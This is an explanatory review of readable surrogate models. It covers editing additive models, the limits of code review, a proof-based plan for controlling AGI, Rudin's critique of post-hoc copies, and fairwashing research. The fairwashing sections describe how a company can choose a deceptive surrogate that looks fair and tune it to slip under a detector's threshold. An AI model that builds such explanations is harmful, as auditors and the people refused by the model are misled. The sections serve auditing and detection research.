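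A stored program can't detect when the conditions it was written for have changed. Before each run, the software checks that the new file has the columns the program needs, and this would detect a renamed column. But if next year's file reported costs in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the check would pass and the totals would be a thousand times too small.

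## Reading, editing and reviewing a surrogate as software

When a model is a few lines of code, engineers can handle it like the rest of their code. Ravina and colleagues give this as a main reason for distilling additive models into curves. In their view, distillation turns a new machine-learning problem into a software problem that already has solutions. A reviewer can read the model line by line before it goes live, the version history records who changed which number, and several engineers can work on different curves and merge the results.

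The reviewer also reads the model that will run, rather than a report on its training and testing that may be outdated or inconsistent with the deployed version.

An organization can set limits in advance on the number of segments in a curve, the number of digits in each knot, and whether a curve may change direction. Ravina and colleagues kept four significant digits in all their experiments. They compare such limits to "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", constants that cryptographers choose in a transparent way to avoid suspicion of a hidden weakness. They also expect executives and product managers to be able to help approve a model written this way.

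### Capping the effect of prior offenses

One edit that Ravina and colleagues suggest is a cap on how much a long criminal record can add to a defendant's risk score, which a court might want for policy reasons. In their recidivism model, the curve for prior offenses has three knots. Suppose an engineer decides that no record should add more than 1.0. The obvious edit changes one number:

```
- {{0, -0.8415}, {1, -0.4452}, {38, 2.146}}
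+ {{0, -0.8415}, {1, -0.4452}, {38, 1.0}}
```

Nobody's record now adds more than 1.0, so a reviewer could easily approve the change. But the last knot also sets the slope of the line that starts at one prior offense, and lowering it changes the score of everyone with more than one. For a defendant with ten, the calculation is

```
position = (ln 11 − ln 2) / (ln 39 − ln 2)     = 0.574
before   = −0.4452 + 0.574 · (2.146 + 0.4452)  ≈ 1.04
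after    = −0.4452 + 0.574 · (1.0 + 0.4452)    ≈ 0.38
```

A true cap leaves the curve unchanged until it reaches 1.0 and holds it at 1.0 after that. The original curve reaches 1.0 at about 9.48 prior offenses. The engineer should have moved the last knot to (9.48, 1.0), because every curve is flat beyond its last knot.

| Prior offenses | Original curve | Last value lowered to 1.0 | True cap at 1.0 |
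|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 38 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the defendant with ten prior offenses, the cap should lower the score by 0.04. The mistaken edit lowers it by 0.66, which would almost halve the predicted odds of reoffending. A two-line test catches the error:

```
for n in range(39):
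    assert abs(new_curve(n) - min(old_curve(n), 1.0)) < 0.001
```

The mistaken edit fails the test at two prior offenses, and the correct cap passes. Even a one-number edit needs a test, because the effect of changing one knot is hard to see even when there are only three to read.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for editable models began with a hospital research project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

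A program that learned readable rules found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had lowered these patients' risk of death.

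The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care. They used logistic regression instead, in which a person can change the weight for asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairwise terms on 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843), random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The asthma pattern appeared again and was easy to see in the model. The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause.

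An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion is simple because each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. Choosing a new value is harder because few of the asthma patients went without intensive treatment, so the records contain little evidence of how dangerous that would be. Deleting the term gives asthma no effect on the score, which probably still understates the risk.

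In a talk, Caruana (2022) advised modelers to keep suspect features during training and edit their terms afterwards. Without asthma in the data, the model could learn much of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to spot. He also pointed out that the unedited model suits a health insurer because it correctly describes what happens to patients under existing care. It needs editing only when a hospital uses it to decide how to treat patients.

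This makes the edit awkward to test. On held-out records from the same hospitals, the asthma pattern improves predictions, so removing it is likely to lower measured accuracy. An engineer who rejects every edit that lowers accuracy would reject this one. The test has to describe the intended behavior instead:

```
assert risk(patient, asthma=True) >= risk(patient, asthma=False)
```

If asthma appears in no pair term, checking a single patient is enough, because an additive model changes everyone's score by the same amount.

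### Experts as editors

Most physicians do not edit code, but they can edit an additive model in GAM Changer, a program presented in *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022). They select part of a curve and smooth it, flatten it or make it increase monotonically. After every change, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the change affects. It saves each edit with a time and a message, as Git does for code.

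A physician used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for it to be higher than at 95°F, and it dipped several times between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician removed the peak and the dips, fearing that a child could die because a reading fell in one of them. The predicted risk also fell at very low blood pressures. The physician raised it, even though most such readings are probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are riskier, they would lower the predicted risk instead.

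They also edited the pneumonia model, whose predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100. They raised the risk after that age to the level for slightly younger patients. The edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it added two false alarms among the 28 patients affected, a group in which women were overrepresented.

Experts do not always agree on what to fix. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of them found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth would not change it without consulting a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship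 they want". The edit history makes such changes visible, but a person still has to judge whether they are justified.

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of an explainable boosting machine that predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within three days. Two senior physicians and the model's developer went through all 85 terms in four hours. They found problems in 33 terms and removed 18. The team could not clearly determine the effects of 17 terms, 13 contradicted medical knowledge, and 8 reflected how the hospital had collected its data. For instance, five curves for a blood-clotting test depended on a measuring procedure that the hospital had since changed.

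The team had trouble deciding which terms were acceptable, because most were at least partly problematic. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that different reviewers would often disagree. The reviewers noticed that they made up explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also tended to trust the model more when they understood a curve less.

The model's AUC was 0.681 before the developers added five terms that each combined two features, and 0.646 afterwards. During the review, the team removed all five terms as unreadable, along with 13 single-feature curves, and the AUC rose to 0.680. Removing the 13 curves therefore made almost no difference to the AUC.

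Edits based on expert knowledge can also make a model much less accurate. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) concerns the sideways movement of wet ground during an earthquake. A model trained on data from Christchurch, New Zealand, had learned that very shallow groundwater makes this movement less likely, which contradicts soil physics. Only 21 training sites had water that close to the surface, and the ground moved at two of them. The researchers replaced three curves and parts of three pair terms with versions that follow the physics.

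| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| False alarms | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases | 13.2% | 12.8% |

They consider this an acceptable tradeoff for a model that agrees with known physics. But they suspect that the ground stayed still at those sites for reasons missing from the data, such as soil type. In that case, the strange curve was making up for the missing information, and correcting it made the model worse for Christchurch. The edited model might work better elsewhere, but showing that would require data from other earthquakes.

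### Clear models and missed mistakes

A team can spend hours on a model before approving it, but a person who then uses it may have only a minute for each case, and seeing its formula does not necessarily help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight but made the same predictions either way, so differences in behavior came from the presentation.

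People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The table shows whether seeing the formula affected how well people corrected that price.

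| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Corrected the mistake less, but only without the warning |

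Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so many numbers that they overlooked how odd the apartment was. The eight-feature formula, which showed the most numbers, led to the worst guesses about the model and the worst price estimates in the first two experiments. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they request it.

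The participants were members of the public estimating house prices, so the results may not apply to engineers or doctors. The researchers had designed the misleading apartments by reading the formula and noticing the large sum for each bathroom, which is much closer to code review than the participants' task was. The formula helped the researchers find weaknesses in advance, even though it distracted participants who were judging one apartment at a time.

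### How much code people can review

Short code can still be hard to read. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, give the example of a compact function that finds the day of the week using month offsets stored as characters in a string. Five developers all gave it the lowest readability rating, but four established automatic measures ranked it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

Wang and Barr's own measure is a linear formula with 11 named features, including the number of operators per line, the length of the longest line, and how hard it is for a language model to predict the names and constants in the code. Across 1,100 samples, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.63 with human ratings, compared with about 0.54 for the best earlier measure. Curve code might do badly on the feature for constants, since it consists largely of numbers like −0.4452 with no explanation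 in the surrounding code. But the samples were ordinary code rather than fitted models, and the human ratings do not measure whether a reader could predict the code's output.

Reviewers are also short of time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from a large software company where employees had wide access to AI. AI wrote code faster than people could review it. Reviewers had more changes to review, the changes were larger, and some developers took too little responsibility for the code they submitted. Employees who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is a correlation, and people with the most to review may also be the most likely to use AI for it.

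Surrogates could make the backlog worse. A fitting program can produce thousands of them, and retraining a model may change nearly every number in its code, so the reviewer has to start again. In ordinary software, a reviewer can ask the author why a line is there. No person chose the value 2.146 in the recidivism model, so the reviewer can only compare it with the data and what experts know.

How long a surrogate can be and still be readable depends on the reader's task. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, predicting a model's output was manageable with a two-feature formula and much harder with an eight-feature one. An expert team checking each part of an additive model can handle far more. Caruana and colleagues prefer to show experts every term when there are fewer than 100, and Hegselmann and colleagues set 100 terms as their upper limit. Neither group tested where reviewers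 begin to miss errors, so 100 is only a rule of thumb.

Ravina and colleagues trained a five-segment model to rank web searches. It has 136 terms, each a curve, and up to 1,632 numbers. At three minutes per term, reviewing it would take about seven hours. At the same rate, reviewing the 4,456-term additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict hospital readmissions would take more than 220 hours.

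They didn't try to examine all of it, but showed the terms that most affected individual patients, which they say usually number fewer than 100. A doctor can follow a single prediction this way, but a dangerous pattern could stay hidden among the other terms until somebody happened to check the prediction for a patient it affected.

### Proofs about extracted code

A computer can check a proof about a program that is too long for anyone to read. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this. They propose the following steps:

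1. Neural networks learn how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must and must not do.
3. AI turns what the networks have learned into ordinary code and finds a proof that the code meets the specification.
4. Powerful hardware runs only code that comes with a valid proof.

They do not expect the code to perform worse than the network. In their view, neural networks are powerful because gradient descent can improve them in small steps, whereas searching directly through possible programs is extremely slow. After training, that advantage no longer matters, and ordinary code could run the same algorithm.

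Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. The first is for a language model to write down what it has learned, but they worry that doing this fully may require an AI that is already as capable as people, by which point it could be too late for safety. The second is for another AI to read the network's weights and extract the algorithm. Either way, people would not need to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is simple. A program that checks proofs in the Metamath language has only about 300 lines of Python.

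A reader can prove from the curve for prior offenses that a longer record never lowers the score. The curve's knots have the values −0.8415, −0.4452 and 2.146, and the curve rises steadily from each value to the next. The proof covers every possible number of prior offenses, including numbers that nobody has tested.

But the mistaken edit passes the same proof, because −0.8415, −0.4452 and 1.0 also rise. It still passes if the specification also says that no record may contribute more than 1.0. The proof fails only if the specification also requires the new curve to match the old one wherever the old one was below 1.0. A proof therefore rules out only the errors that the people who wrote the specification thought of. It also can't show that the court's records are correct, that the score predicts reoffending, or that the forest behind the curve behaves the same way. Like the proofs about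 copied control policies, this proof protects people only if the proven code replaces the original model.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting their plan with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and setting aside ones as complex as "don't drive humanity extinct". They also acknowledge that a proof about a machine depends on an approximate mathematical model of it, and they list bounding the model's errors as an open problem.

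Extraction may be the hardest step. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but exact extraction has worked mainly on small networks. A whole language model may have no short equivalent, as Huang and colleagues suspect. Tegmark and Omohundro could answer that the code need not be short if a computer checks it. But then people could not review the code themselves and would have to rely entirely on the specification.

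They also argue that theirs is the only path to safe AGI, because a computer has a finite number of states. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is correct when no proof exists, but a true property may remain unproved because its shortest proof is too long to find.

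## When a readable copy misleads about the original

Rudin argues that nobody should explain a black box with a copy when the decisions matter. Her argument has four steps:

1. If the copy disagrees with the black box on some cases, it gives a wrong account of those cases.
2. Nobody knows for certain which cases those are, so nobody can trust the copy or, by extension, the black box.
3. If the copy agreed on every case, it would equal the black box, and the black box would be unnecessary.
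4. Either way, people should use a readable model from the start.

The first step is simple arithmetic. A copy with 90 percent fidelity gives a wrong account of one case in ten.

The second claim is too strong. A refused applicant already knows the black box's answer and can check whether the copy gives the same one. If it doesn't, the copy has clearly failed for that applicant. This check misses failures where the answers match but the reasons differ. A bad explanation also doesn't change the evidence about the black box's own accuracy.

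The third step treats two models that compute the same function as if they were equally readable. Vidal and colleagues' exact trees give the same answers as the original forests on every input, but a person can follow a case through a tree much more easily. People need the forest to find such a tree, but can then make decisions with the tree alone.

Rudin accepts black boxes for exploring data and acknowledges that finding a good readable model can be computationally hard. She expects one to exist because a finite data set usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. That is a reason to look for a readable model, and distillation is one way to do so. Ravina and colleagues got better search rankings from curves copied from a teacher model than from curves trained directly, while NeuroRule's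 short rules gained little from having a teacher. The fourth step therefore depends on the task, and somebody has to try both distillation and direct training.

Rudin proposes two rules that would force people to try building readable models. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

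Her argument is strongest when the black box keeps making the decisions. Every disagreement between the copy and the black box then affects a real person, and engineers have two models to troubleshoot. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the 130 or more factors that COMPAS uses, about 73 percent of forms will contain an error. A copy that uses only age and prior offenses would give the same explanation whether or not the rest of the form was correct.

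*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that explanations of a black box can be useful if people set bounds on them and test them. This is reasonable, but the usual test is fidelity, which measures how closely the copy's outputs match the original's, and a copy can pass it while using a different rule from the original's.

### A sensible rule that hides another

Suppose a lender's black-box model rejects every applicant born abroad and approves everyone else. Most applicants born abroad have a short credit history in the country, and most others have a long one.

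| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history under five years | 175 | 25 |
| Longer credit history | 25 | 775 |

An analyst copies the black-box model with the rule "refuse if the credit history is under five years". The rule matches the model's decisions on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95 percent. It looks like ordinary caution, but it leaves out place of birth, which the model uses. An immigrant who believed the rule would wait until they had five years of credit history, apply again and be refused again.

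The 95 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because a copy that approved everybody would score 80 percent. The people most likely to ask for an explanation are the 200 whom the black box refused, and the copy refuses only 175 of them.

Anyone who can query the black box can expose the real rule by changing one applicant's place of birth and nothing else. An auditor who has only past decisions must rely on the 50 applicants for whom the two traits differ. If the traits always matched, there would be no such applicants and the copy would have perfect fidelity. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses a case like this to prove that a copy with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Its black box uses a forbidden feature, and the copy uses an acceptable one that always has the same value.

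The same confusion can make a model look worse than it is. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear copy can't fit a curved effect of age, and its race term may account for part of what it misses. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all, although its scores would still differ between racial groups because of features correlated with race.

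### Which copies law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading copies change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and showed them the 37 features in a data set of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. The students most wanted a model to leave out race and gender, and to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

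The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students favored. It was a set of if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants and present it as a black box to the others. They also made three copies of the model. To get the most misleading one, they barred the search from using race or gender and rewarded it for including the favored features.

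Each of 41 students saw either the model or one copy, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Copy with race, gender and both favored features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Copy with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Copy with only the favored features | 98.2% | 88% |

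The two copies that used the favored features differed by 0.7 points in fidelity and 78 points in trust. The students' written reasons confirmed that they had mostly looked for race and gender. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but this evidently did little. With only about ten students per row, the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the small groups.

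The other six students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and the method helps only if the user thinks to ask about the right feature and the tool's owner allows the question.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a different remedy on answers from language models. It measured false trust, the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. False trust was very high when explanations argued only for the answer and lowest when they gave points for and against it. A company could similarly list the cases a surrogate gets wrong next to its rule.

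### Choosing a copy that looks fair

Reading the credit-history rule does not reveal the lender's real rule, but counting whom it refuses does. It refuses 87.5 percent of applicants born abroad and 3 percent of the others. A dishonest company could look for a copy that passes this check too. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the title word to mean creating a false impression that a model is fair.

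A company may be tempted to do this because regulators and the public want fair decisions, but making a model fairer can worsen its performance for the groups it favors. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes these incentives and calls enforcing the relevant laws an open problem.

A copy can mislead about the original even when the two disagree on only a few cases. Suppose a black box approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A copy refuses five of the approved men, approves five of the refused women, and agrees on everyone else. Its fidelity is 95 percent, but its gap in approval rates is 10 points instead of 20.

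Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search with a program called LaundryML. They modified CORELS, the same algorithm that produced Rudin's readable rule list for predicting arrests. LaundryML labels a group of complainants with the black box's answers and looks for rule lists that minimize

```
(1 − β) · disagreement + β · gap between groups + λ · number of rules
```

A higher *β* puts more weight on looking fair. The program lists 50 candidates for each setting, and the company picks the most convenient. The researchers kept the candidates whose gap was at most half the black box's, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

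The black boxes were random forests. On census data, used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the chosen rule list had a fidelity of 0.908 and cut the gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. On ProPublica's data about reoffending, the chosen list cut the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but its fidelity was only 0.748. An auditor should reject a copy that disagrees with the original on a quarter of decisions, so the attack was convincing only on the census data.

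Explaining one decision at a time made deception easier. In the census data, 2,634 of the women the model rejected were in groups of similar people where it favored men. For each woman, LaundryML found a local rule list that reproduced her rejection and showed no gap between men and women.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four data sets with several kinds of black box and copy. They looked for logistic regressions at most half as unfair as the black box. The fidelity of these copies stayed above 92 percent on the census data, 96 percent on bank marketing, 90 percent on credit card defaults and 81 percent on COMPAS, only slightly below that of honest copies.

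An auditor mostly could not catch the company by testing a copy on people it had not seen, because the copies had similar fidelity and similar gaps on new people. The copies also matched models they were not built to imitate. One agreed with its original neural network on 95 percent of cases, and with three other models trained for the same task on 93 to 95 percent. A company could therefore update its black box and keep using the old explanation.

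Fairwashing works because many models can perform almost equally well, which is also why Rudin hopes to find a readable one. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much these models differ by computing the smallest and largest fairness gaps among all copies above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a single copy is poor evidence that the black box is fair, even if the company chose it honestly.

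### Detecting a copy chosen to deceive

In the example with 200 applicants, the copy has 95 percent fidelity for both men and women, so comparing those figures doesn't show that it makes opposite mistakes for the two groups. It turns 8 percent of the men's approvals into refusals and 8 percent of the women's refusals into approvals.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, which looks for this pattern. For each group, it calculates separately how often the copy reverses the black box's approvals and refusals. It combines the differences between the groups into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The auditor needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received, and permission to query the copy.

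Choosing the threshold is difficult because honest copies can also make a black box look fairer. Let *T* be the share of the black box's approvals that the copy also approves, and *F* the share of its refusals that the copy approves. If both are the same for men and women, then

```
copy's gap = (T − F) · black box's gap
```

With *T* at 0.95 and *F* at 0.05, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 18 without anyone intending it. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some shrinkage is unavoidable when the black box is unfair and the copy is imperfect, so an auditor who sets the threshold too low will accuse honest companies.

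In one experiment on COMPAS data, halving the copy's gap quadrupled the divergence, so deliberate fairwashing was clearly detectable. The researchers then assumed that the company knew about the detector and searched for the fairest copy that would escape it. For a black box with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let through a copy with no gap. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest copy that escaped had a gap of 0.107. The company could therefore hide half the unfairness even at the stricter threshold, though the researchers call the detector robust. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise concludes that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

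An auditor who has the real decisions and knows each person's group can also calculate the black box's gap between groups without using a copy. That is the better way to find out whether the decisions are unequal. The detector is useful for judging whether the company's stated reasons are honest.

Both checks fail if the company doctors the decisions it hands over. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests for this by comparing the company's answers with a second source. On census data, the test caught the company 80 percent of the time when it changed answers at random and 57 percent of the time when it shifted its scores.

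### Comparing the copy with what happened

An auditor can make a copy independently instead of relying on one the company chose. Tan and colleagues do this in *Distill-and-Compare*, then compare the copy's curves with those of a second additive model trained on the same people's true outcomes. Where the curves differ by more than chance would explain, the black box may be using a feature in a way the outcomes don't support.

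They deliberately include race and gender as inputs to the copy, even if the black box does not use them. Leaving a feature out would only hide its influence among correlated features, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. In the lending example, an analyst who included place of birth would have found the real rule immediately.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the case against explaining black boxes after the fact, including the claim that such explanations match the model's actual reasoning only by chance. Two of Tan and colleagues' checks count against that claim. The first used a published formula that scores how likely a person stopped by New York police is to carry a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The copy recovered all three values and gave the other features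 zero. In the second check, on Chicago police data, the features that the copy rightly ignored included race and sex, even though these helped the outcome model make predictions.

On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of prior offenses but disagreed about other features. The copy assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to people aged 18 and 19.

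These findings are less certain than the checks. The copy's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so missing features, which the researchers' statistical test had indicated, are a more likely cause than too little data. If COMPAS uses something that correlates with race and is absent from the public data, its effect may appear in the copy's race curve. That would be the same mistake Rudin sees in ProPublica's analysis.

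Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of several causes produced a given difference without further tests. The true outcomes may also reflect discrimination, in which case a score that matches them perfectly is still unfair. An auditor can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but finding the cause of a difference requires access to the black box.

### When a model resists copying

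If a few simple curves cannot reproduce a model's accuracy, Ravina and colleagues would question whether the model was transparent in the first place, as with the two erratic functions in their Chrome Web Store ranker. On this view, an organization could refuse to deploy any model that its engineers cannot distill into an agreed form.

Their evidence comes from teachers that were already additive, so each curve had an exact counterpart to match. With an ordinary black box, a poor copy may result from the form chosen for the surrogate. A rule that is easy to read in one form can need hundreds of leaves as a tree, and an additive model leaves out interactions. Training can also fail to find a good copy that exists, as Stanton and colleagues showed. An engineer would have to try several forms and training methods before attributing a poor copy to the teacher.

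Passing the test is even weaker evidence. The lender that refuses everyone born abroad would pass easily, and the approved copy could be the rule about credit history.
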